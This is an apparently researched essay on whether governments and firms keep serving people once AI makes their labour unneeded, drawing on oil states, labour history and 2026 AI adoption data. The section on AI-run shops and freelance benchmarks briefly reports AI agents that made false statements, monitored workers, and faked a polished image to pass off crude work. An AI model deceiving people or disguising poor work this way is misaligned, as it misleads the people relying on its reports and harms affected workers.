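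The comparison with horses fails in several ways. Horses owned no property, so they received none of the profit when tractors made farms more productive. They could not vote to tax tractors, choose how many foals to have, or learn new work such as repairing tractors. Farms needed horses but did not exist to serve them, whereas firms and governments are supposed to work for people as customers and citizens.

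Some of these differences protect certain people better than others. A worker with no savings has no more property to live on than a horse did, and so depends on votes, relatives and the law. Property and voting rights also protect people only while a state enforces them. The comparison with horses is therefore a poor forecast for humanity as a whole, but it reasonably describes what the labour market alone would do for someone whose work had become worth less than their food.

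Leontief's prediction has not come true so far. More than 40 years later, labour still receives over half of what American businesses outside farming produce. That is weak evidence against him, because demand for horses also held up until a machine could do nearly all their work.

### Why being needed mattered

Early farmers had poor health for thousands of years, and British workers had nearly flat pay for decades, even though production depended on them. Farms and factories could operate with workers who were short, tired and often ill.

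But because production still depended on people, their welfare could recover. In Britain, the process that held wages down also produced the capital that later raised them. Every new mill and railway needed people to run it, so as capital accumulated, workers became scarcer and employers had to pay them more. The link between dependence on labour and recovery is harder to show for farming, where milk and migration may account for much of the gain in height. Farming communities still needed people to plough and harvest, though, and people were still there to benefit when conditions improved.

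Horses had no such second phase. Tractors didn't need horses, so more investment in tractors did not make horses scarce. In both human cases, production still needed people, and their welfare eventually recovered. If AI could run the mills and railways and build new ones, more capital would no longer make workers scarce, and the mechanism that ended Engels' pause would no longer work.

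## Whether stopping a harmful course has depended on people being needed

Engels' pause ended once British employers had built up so much capital that they needed more workers to use it. A broader claim is that societies correct harmful courses because the people harmed can withhold something, such as their labour, taxes, votes or purchases. If so, people would lose this power as AI made them less useful. Governments have tried to reduce leaded petrol use, damage to the ozone layer and long working hours, with very different results.

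### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead is a petrol additive that prevents knocking, the noise of fuel burning unevenly in an engine. Engineers at General Motors discovered this effect in 1921, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive. Several local authorities banned the fuel, and the manufacturer suspended sales the following year. The US Surgeon General then set up a committee, which studied the question for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed in 1926.

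General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey jointly owned the company that sold the lead additive and made large profits from it. Alcohol also prevents knocking, but no company could patent it. Drivers got better fuel at little extra cost. The exhaust harmed everyone who breathed it, especially young children, because lead damages the developing brain.

The additive stayed on the market for another half century, until carmakers needed petrol without it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 forced them to cut exhaust pollution, and most did so by fitting catalytic converters, which lead ruins. So American regulators required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974. They also limited lead on health grounds, and tightened the limit in the 1980s after surveys showed that lead in people's blood fell along with lead in petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in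 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it.

The children had nothing to withhold from the companies. Their parents could vote, but few knew about the harm, since the industry paid for most of the research on it until the 1960s. Voters helped indirectly, because Congress passed the Clean Air Act amid widespread anger about smog. Even so, regulators had an easier task once a powerful industry wanted the same thing.

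### Why the ozone treaty came quickly

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, a region high in the atmosphere that blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Later amendments required them to stop almost completely by 1996. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

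Limiting CFCs took an established product from chemical companies but benefited almost everybody else. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed controls but came to support an international limit in 1986. It hoped to sell substitutes, and a treaty would bind its competitors too.

The United States, which used the most CFCs, also had reason to cut them regardless of what other countries did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion up to 2075 and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. In the layoff trap, by contrast, a firm that holds back alone loses money.

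Poorer countries had less reason to join. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, a fund paid for their new equipment, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

Many American consumers did stop buying CFC sprays in the mid-1970s, before their government banned most of them. But this was an easy sacrifice, because a roll-on deodorant works about as well as a spray. Choosing AI that only helps people work over AI that replaces them may be a much larger sacrifice, if Sytsma's comparison of Tool World and Agent World is roughly right. The ozone treaty therefore shows that countries can stop a shared harm quickly when stopping requires little sacrifice, but it is weak evidence about harder cases.

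### Why working hours stopped falling

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes suggested that people might work 15 hours a week within a century. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that output per hour has risen about eightfold since then. Workers in industrial countries worked more than 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and about 1,800 by 2000, but most of that decline had happened by the 1970s. Today people typically work between 1,350 and over 2,200 hours a year, depending on the country, compared with 780 under Keynes's 15-hour week.

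Dasdan blames competition. Suppose a bakery pays each baker $800 for a 40-hour week, and he makes 400 loaves in that time. A better oven lets him make 500. If the bakery cuts his week to 32 hours at the same pay, he still makes 400 loaves, and each one still costs $2 in wages. A rival that keeps its bakers for 40 hours pays only $1.60 a loaf in wages and can charge less. Each bakery therefore expands output, even if every owner and baker would prefer that all bakeries shortened the week.

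This explanation, which Dasdan presents in a preliminary working paper, assumes that people would prefer the shorter week. Many might rather have the extra money, in which case long hours would harm nobody. Customers also gain from cheaper bread. The clear losers are people who would accept lower pay for more free time but cannot find an employer who offers it.

Europeans have cut their working hours further than Americans. In 2023, the average German worked about 1,340 hours and the average American about 1,800. Dasdan cites research by Alberto Alesina and colleagues that attributes most of the difference between Europe and the United States to labour regulations. European unions in declining industries had campaigned for these rules to share out the remaining work. In 1984, German metalworkers struck for about seven weeks for a 35-hour week. They won 38.5 hours at first and reached 35 in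 1995. France passed a law for a 35-hour week around 2000, but later governments made overtime easier. Dasdan regards Europe's gains as partial, hard to maintain and likely to erode.

Working hours fit the claim about withholding better than petrol or ozone does, because the metalworkers got shorter weeks by refusing to work. But American employers need their workers just as much as German ones do, and Americans still work longer hours. Germans have stronger unions and labour laws, so being needed helped workers only when they could refuse together.

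### A famous collapse that probably did not happen

Recent work has overturned the story that the population of Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, collapsed before Europeans arrived in 1722. Writers on self-destruction often cite this story, in which the islanders cut down all their trees. In 2024, geneticists analyzed the genomes of 15 islanders and found no sign of a collapse in the 1600s. The population seems to have grown until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raids and smallpox removed or killed most of the islanders. Also in 2024, archaeologists used satellite images to measure the island's rock gardens and estimated that the gardens could have supported only about 3,000 people, far too few for the collapse story to be true.

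### How rulers came to bargain with their subjects

The argument about AI concerns how a government treats its people in general, as well as how it responds to particular harms. The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how European governments came to depend on their subjects and grant them rights, which is the history behind what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment.

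Tilly argued that European rulers built states mainly as a by-product of fighting wars. Wars required money and men, which rulers had to get from people who could hide them, flee or resist. Rulers could seize what they needed by force, but soldiers collecting taxes could not fight the enemy, so rulers often bargained instead. In return for taxes and service, they confirmed the privileges of towns, summoned assemblies and let subjects bring complaints to court. After the French Revolution, states conscripted much larger armies from their own populations, so they had to bargain with ordinary people too.

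Russia's tsars needed millions of serfs as farmers and soldiers, but that need alone did not give the serfs rights. Landlords kept them on the estates and supplied the recruits. A serf could not legally leave, while a merchant in Amsterdam who disliked the terms could lend his money elsewhere. Tilly explained this difference by distinguishing states that relied on merchants' capital from states that relied mainly on force.

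He also noticed that the governments of many countries that became independent in the twentieth century did not have to bargain with their people, because foreign powers gave them weapons and money. Their armies could grow strong without much help from the population, and faced few limits on how they used that strength.

Outside Europe, the link between taxes and representation is less certain. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, found little evidence that people there responded to taxation by demanding that governments account for the money. Heavy taxes caused revolts, but the rebels did not turn these revolts into pressure for democracy.

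### Why governments extended the vote

Fear of revolt seems to have persuaded many governments to let poorer men vote. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that in the British election of 1831, which opened the way to the Reform Act of 1832, places with more Swing Riots nearby were more likely to elect supporters of reform. Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. The political scientist Adam Przeworski surveyed extensions of the vote across the world and reached a similar conclusion for poor men, but found that women more often got the vote because parties expected to win their support.

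Unlike a strike, a riot could threaten a government that did not need the rioters' work. But the success of a revolt often depends on whether soldiers are willing to shoot at the crowd, so this threat also depends partly on the government needing people as soldiers.

War also sometimes helped people win the vote. In 1918, while millions of men were in uniform, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all British men over 21 and to many women over 30. But New Zealand had let women vote in 1893 without a war, and Swiss women had to wait until 1971.

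The American South is the strongest evidence that being needed does not protect the vote. Southern landowners depended heavily on Black workers at the end of the nineteenth century, yet southern states took the vote away from almost all of them with literacy tests, poll taxes and violence. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Landowners still needed Black workers, but the state and armed mobs could punish those who tried to organise, and the federal government did not step in.

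### Why governments passed factory laws

Britain's Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited children under 13 to 48 hours of work a week. It provided for inspectors to enforce these rules. Mill owners had gained from the children's cheap labour, and parents from their wages. The children could not vote or organise a sizeable strike.

Adults acted for the children, with mixed motives. Evangelical politicians thought the work was cruel. Adult mill workers wanted shorter hours for themselves, which they expected to get if mills could not run without children. The economist Howard Marvel argued that some large manufacturers also had a commercial reason to support the law. Their steam engines could run at any hour, while smaller rivals with water wheels had to work long days when the river was high.

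The army's needs played a more obvious part in Prussia. A general reported in 1828 that the industrial districts of the Rhineland could not supply enough healthy recruits, and blamed night work by children. In 1839 Prussia banned factories from employing children under nine. Britain had a similar scare when many volunteers for the Boer War turned out to be unfit, and in 1906 Parliament allowed local authorities to provide school meals. These governments protected children partly because they would need them as soldiers, a motive that AI might remove. The British act of 1833 is harder to explain that way.

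### Whether oil makes governments less democratic

Governments funded mainly by oil offer a more direct test. They can raise money from a few wells and terminals, so they depend less on taxing a productive population. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets much of its revenue this way, usually from foreign buyers, and few of its people help produce that revenue.

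Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and used its oil exports as a share of GDP to predict its score five years later. He controlled for income, mineral exports, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, the year, and the country's democracy score at the start of the five years.

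A country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, whose oil exports were worth about 45% of GDP, would score about 1.5 points lower because of those exports. The effect was larger in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 a head began to export $10 billion of oil a year, its score would drop by 0.93 points, compared with 0.16 points if its income were $8,000 a head. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not, perhaps because farming employs many people and the money goes to them first.

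Ross then tested several explanations. Governments that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and purchases were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the apparent effect of oil by 17%. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7%, and allowing for military spending by 6%. Most of oil's effect remained unexplained. The effect of taxes disappeared when he looked two or three years ahead, so people seemed to respond to a tax rise immediately or not at all. Oil states spent more on their armed forces but employed a similar share of workers as soldiers, so oil had not freed these governments from needing soldiers.

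Ross noted in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time. Comparisons between countries can confuse the effect of oil with other causes. Saudi Arabia, for example, might be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, such as its history as a monarchy.

### The dispute over two centuries of data

In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past, using data from as far back as 1800, and found no sign that oil or minerals had made them less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on such resources, only eight showed the pattern that a resource curse would produce. In 19, democracy and resource wealth had tended to rise together.

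Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and pointed out that no country produced as much as $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and that only four did in 1949. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments in most oil-exporting developing countries took over the industry. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. If oil harms democracy by making governments rich, it should have had little effect before the 1970s.

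The data fit this explanation. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the difference was fivefold.

They also objected to comparing oil states only with their own past. Suppose a farmer tries a new fertiliser in a rainy year and his yield rises by 10%. If his neighbours' yields rise by 30% without it, the fertiliser has probably done harm. Similarly, oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries became much more so.

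Even if Andersen and Ross are right, the effect is modest. They estimate that a $2,618 increase in oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if it came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Among major producers after 1984, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in these scores.

Later researchers have disagreed about the result. Lall filled in missing data statistically and got results that supported Andersen and Ross. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* that the effect after 1980 was not robust. Smith and Waldner (2021) report large differences between regions and substantial evidence against a political curse in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Brooks and Kurtz think in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* that researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade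 earlier. On one view they describe, oil strengthens whatever kind of government a country already has. If so, money from AI could stabilise a democracy as well as a dictatorship.

### What happens when the oil runs down

If easy money, such as oil revenue, lets governments ignore their people, those governments should become more responsive when the money declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested this with 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic than before.

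That count is less impressive than it sounds, because much of the world became more democratic in the 1980s and 1990s. The researchers therefore also measured each country's change relative to the trend among the other producers:

| Countries | Number | Rise in democracy score after 15 years, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 9 |
| Production peaked before 1980 | 14 | 8 (could be chance) |
| Production peaked after 1980 | 22 | 13 |
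| Peaked after 1980, smaller producers | 16 | 14 |
| Peaked after 1980, larger producers | 6 | 20 |

The differences between smaller and larger producers could also be chance. (The separate figures for them are both above 13 because each group has its own trend for comparison.)

The order of events supports the explanation. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was lower by about 10% of GDP after ten years. Protests for democracy became more common, and elections became more competitive. Government violence did not decline until about ten years after the peak, so people were not protesting simply because it had become safer.

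This is the best evidence in the oil literature that governments give people more say when they need them more. Some other event might have coincided with the peaks, although Andersen and colleagues think this is unlikely. The countries also remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

Individual cases vary a great deal. *Petro-states, oil shocks, and regime change* (2024) compares Venezuela and Ecuador after the oil price collapsed in 2014 and 2015. Venezuela became more authoritarian, while Ecuador tried to become more democratic. The study attributes the difference partly to Venezuela's more cohesive hardliners and the greater reach of its army and paramilitaries. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that oil is not the source of the political problems in Guyana, a new oil producer.

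### Oil states that look after their people

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had long-ruling autocrats. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2024) attribute the difference to what rulers feared. Oman faced an armed rebellion in its southern province in the 1960s and 1970s, and the sultan used schools, clinics and jobs to win people over. They then tested the idea worldwide, partly by comparing countries that had faced such threats with weighted combinations of similar countries that had not. They conclude that the threat of subversion gives the rulers of oil states a motive to provide generous welfare. Saudi Arabia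 seemed to respond the same way during the Arab uprisings of 2011, when its king announced more than $100 billion of new spending.

Rulers can therefore look after people they don't need if they fear them. Welfare may shrink again if the fear passes, but Omanis kept their schools and clinics for decades after the rebellion ended.

Qatar is an even clearer example of people being needed but treated badly. Foreigners do nearly all the private-sector work, but they cannot vote or form unions, and until 2020 most needed their employer's permission to change jobs. Citizens, who are about a tenth of the population, pay no income tax, receive free health care and often hold well-paid government jobs, although the economy depends on them much less. Qatar needs foreign workers as a group, but each worker has little bargaining power because employers can recruit a replacement from abroad.

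Norway found oil in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service and a free press. Its governments taxed the oil companies heavily, took large stakes in the fields, and from 1996 saved much of the money in a public fund. Parliament decides how much of it to spend, and voters can remove a government that wastes it. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large windfall. But oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, and Norwegians still pay high taxes and do most of the country's work, so the example is not evidence that such institutions would survive if the state no longer needed people.

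### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the oil argument to AI. It argues that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. A government builds schools because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. A technology company offers good pay and free meals because its engineers could leave for a rival.

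Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine expect capable AI to weaken both reasons. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. A shift from the OECD pattern towards the Saudi one would be a sign that the curse had begun.

They also answer the common objection that people will always want some human services. Parents may prefer a human teacher to a machine, but a government that no longer profits from educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools. A country that taxed its AI companies to support its citizens might also fall behind countries that didn't.

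Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, which gives countries like Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and their people's skills, whereas AI would keep improving. They also doubt that people could copy Oman's rebels, because automated surveillance and weapons would make revolt harder, and a ruler who had bought people off could return to repression once he felt safe.

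### How far the comparison with oil holds

Oil states need people for work that a fully automated state could do without them. In late 1978, striking Iranian oil workers cut oil production by about three quarters. The government needed relatively few oil workers, but it could not manage without them. The Shah had also spent much of Iran's oil money on his army, but many conscripts deserted, and he fled in January 1979. Software could run the wells and machines could replace the conscripts, so the oil studies may understate how far AI would weaken people's position.

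Oil states also depend on foreign buyers, most of whom live in countries whose economies run on human work and spending. Those buyers can refuse to trade, as many governments did with apartheid South Africa. If most large economies automated together, fewer buyers would answer to human voters. Discontented people elsewhere would also have fewer successful democracies to point to.

Other differences make the comparison weaker. An oil field can't be moved abroad, and the government of the country it lies in usually owns it. Private companies own the leading AI systems and could move some of their computers abroad. Andersen and Ross found no clear oil curse in the decades when foreign companies kept much of the oil profit, so much depends on whether governments capture the profit from AI. The governments of the United States and China might collect enough to fund themselves. A country that imported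 all its AI would lose taxes on wages and gain little in return, so its government might be poor rather than independent of its people.

AI could also make public services far cheaper, whereas oil only provides the money to buy them. If software could teach children and diagnose illness at very little cost, a government would need little reason to offer these services to everybody. This would improve people's health and education, but it would not restore any of their power to object.

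The oil evidence is weakest for established democracies. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find that oil helps autocracies survive but on average has no effect on democracies. Drago and Laine partly accept this, since they think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. But every democracy so far has needed its people. Norway has held free elections for more than half a century since it found oil, but it has also needed Norwegians all that time to nurse the sick, pay taxes and serve in the army.

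## How far AI had replaced people in firms and governments by late 2026

At the end of 2026, American firms and governments still needed people for most of their work. In November, 80.7% of Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job, and unemployment was 4.03%, the lowest since January 2025, as Berger reported in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026). But by then AI could do some kinds of work alone, and a few organisations had let it manage shops, staff and budgets.

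### What AI could do without help

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, but noted that the test could not reliably measure anything longer. In January, METR (2026) had estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

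A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people about 16 hours, and those tasks come with clearer instructions than most jobs do. The horizon therefore does not show that the model can replace an employee for two days. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in measuring how long people take could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 16 hours might be 7 or 37. An error of that size equals only about five months of progress at METR's doubling rate, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

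According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a tenfold increase in AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI.

In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models were quickly gaining the skills that AI research needs, but that these skills were getting harder to measure. Models did worse when success depended on judgement. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical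 arguments.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks these tests overstate what AI does at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real projects than METR's trend predicts. He adds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

The Remote Labor Index consists of real paid freelance projects, such as a 3D model of a ring or an animated advertisement, and human judges compare each AI result with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out and, less than eight months later, on 15.8%. Projects that took people longer were no harder for AI, so a time horizon cannot summarise AI's ability to do this kind of work.

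The same trial tested an automated judge, which accepted about 18% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas people accepted about 6%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. This is a small example of the work that Catalini and colleagues worry about, which looks useful because nobody has checked it.

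AI could score highly on such projects and still be unable to do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. A freelancer also has to find clients and work out what they want. Physical work is further from automation because robots still perform poorly in unpredictable surroundings. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that driverless vehicles have reached mass deployment.

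### Shops under AI management

In 2025, Anthropic put a version of its model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a mini-fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026). The first trial, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, lasted about a month and lost money, partly because employees persuaded Claude to sell them tungsten cubes below cost.

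The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went better. It used newer models and better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring the software to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer.

Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thought the chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses because both ran on the same model. Tyler Cowen's hope that AI systems would check one another may therefore depend on whether they differ enough to make different mistakes.

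Other errors could have been expensive outside an office. The software was prepared to sign a contract on the future price of onions, which American law has banned since 1958. It offered an employee work as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, it accepted an unproven claim that a whole department had backed one employee's suggestion, then announced that this employee was the actual chief executive. People had to fix these problems, deliver the goods and fill the shelves.

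Andon Labs, a start-up that had helped run the trial, then opened a shop on a San Francisco street. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and two human employees to manage, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and interviewed the applicants, but it ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the weekend. The shop's first results showed a loss of about $13,000, a Bloomberg figure repeated in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna estimated that the shop had to make about $500 a day to break even, and rent was half of that.

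Some of the mistakes affected people directly. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that the AI manager made false statements, monitored employees and, because of a system error, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. In September, a reporter found no customers in the shop, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

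In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People were involved at every important step, although news reports presented this as the first time an AI manager had fired a human. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told it to search its records for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. One of the founders thought a human manager would probably have acted much sooner.

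Andon Labs also runs a café in Sweden. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI agent there advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made job offers. People still do the physical work. In Scott Alexander's imaginary battery company, robots replaced the factory workers before a program took over the business. In these trials, AI replaced the manager first, and the workers could still close the shop by staying at home.

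An ordinary shop with Andon Market's results would probably close. This evidence suggests that competition in retail still favours human managers, although the office shop improved considerably within a year.

### AI's part in building AI

Replacement has gone further in AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

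Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to check how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

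Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but research moved only twice as fast. The employees may have overestimated the benefit, or the work that AI speeds up may not be what limits the pace of research.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster. He also repeated METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

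METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Adoption, profits and data centres

In July 2026, 22% of American firms used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). A café that writes its menu with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its lending around one, so the figure shows how widely AI has spread but not how much work it does.

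Large firms are further along in adopting AI. The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. If firms were cutting jobs on a large scale, more of them should have reported an effect on profit, through either lower wage costs or weaker customer spending. The unchanged share fits better with Joseph Fuller's estimate that only about a third of firms' experiments with AI succeed.

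Spending on the machines has grown much faster. After first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The $725 billion would be a little over 2% of US GDP if all of it went to projects in the United States.

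This investment somewhat resembles a closed machine economy, because firms buy chips, buildings and power from other firms. But the four companies earn most of their money from advertising, online shopping and software subscriptions, so they still depend on people as customers, directly or through other firms.

Payments between AI agents might show a closed economy beginning to form, but there are no reliable figures for them. A bank can record that a program paid for computing time without knowing whether a person requested the purchase. Public counts from payment systems built for AI agents include tests and speculative trades.

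### Jobs and young workers

The monthly job figures were too noisy to show much. The first estimates were a gain of 165,000 jobs in October and a loss of 6,000 in November, even though unemployment fell in November. The white-collar industries most exposed to AI were still adding jobs in October, though slowly, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Was Supposed to Come for Our Jobs* (2026).

Whether workers were getting poorer depends on the measure. *Job market strengths and weaknesses in October 2026* (2026), from the activist outlet Fight Back! News, points out that wages rose 3.1% over the year to October, while consumer prices rose 3.7% over the year to September. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' broader measure of hourly pay, which includes benefits, rose 1.0% after inflation over the year to the third quarter.

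The most discussed sign that AI is replacing people concerns workers at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

Other researchers doubt that AI explains much of the gap. Many exposed jobs are in software, where firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back after interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The Stanford team tried to rule out this explanation in an earlier version of its paper by comparing younger and older workers within the same firms, and the gap remained. But a firm short of money may stop hiring beginners before it dismisses experienced staff, so the cutbacks could still explain the gap.

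Two studies from 2025 found that AI had little effect on jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours by 2024. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of American occupations had not changed much faster than it did after earlier technologies such as the internet. Neither study covers the more capable agents of 2026, and both could miss losses confined to recent graduates.

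The gap could also come from employers investing less in workers they expect AI to replace soon, for example by no longer training junior analysts. The Stanford data would show this as lost jobs for young people, even though AI had not yet taken over the work.

### Decisions that governments have handed to software

Governments began automating decisions long before chatbots. Since 2017, German tax offices have been able to assess simple returns without an official reading them, and a taxpayer who disagrees has a month to object.

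Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can happen when people struggle to object. Software compared welfare payments with tax records by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. If a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the software would average her income to $1,000 a fortnight, even when she earned nothing, and the government would demand money back. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people before conceding in a 2019 court case that the method had no proper legal basis. The harm did not require capable AI, since the calculation was simple arithmetic, and courts could still stop it.

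Newer cases involve language models. In 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs used one to look for contracts to cancel. ProPublica found that the program read only the first few pages of each contract and valued some contracts worth $35,000 at $34 million each. The program marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation, and the department said its staff reviewed them before deciding.

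Since January 2026, companies in six states have used AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, should approve certain treatments in advance. Only a clinician can refuse a treatment, and patients can appeal. But the companies receive part of the money that refusals save, so they have a reason to recommend more refusals.

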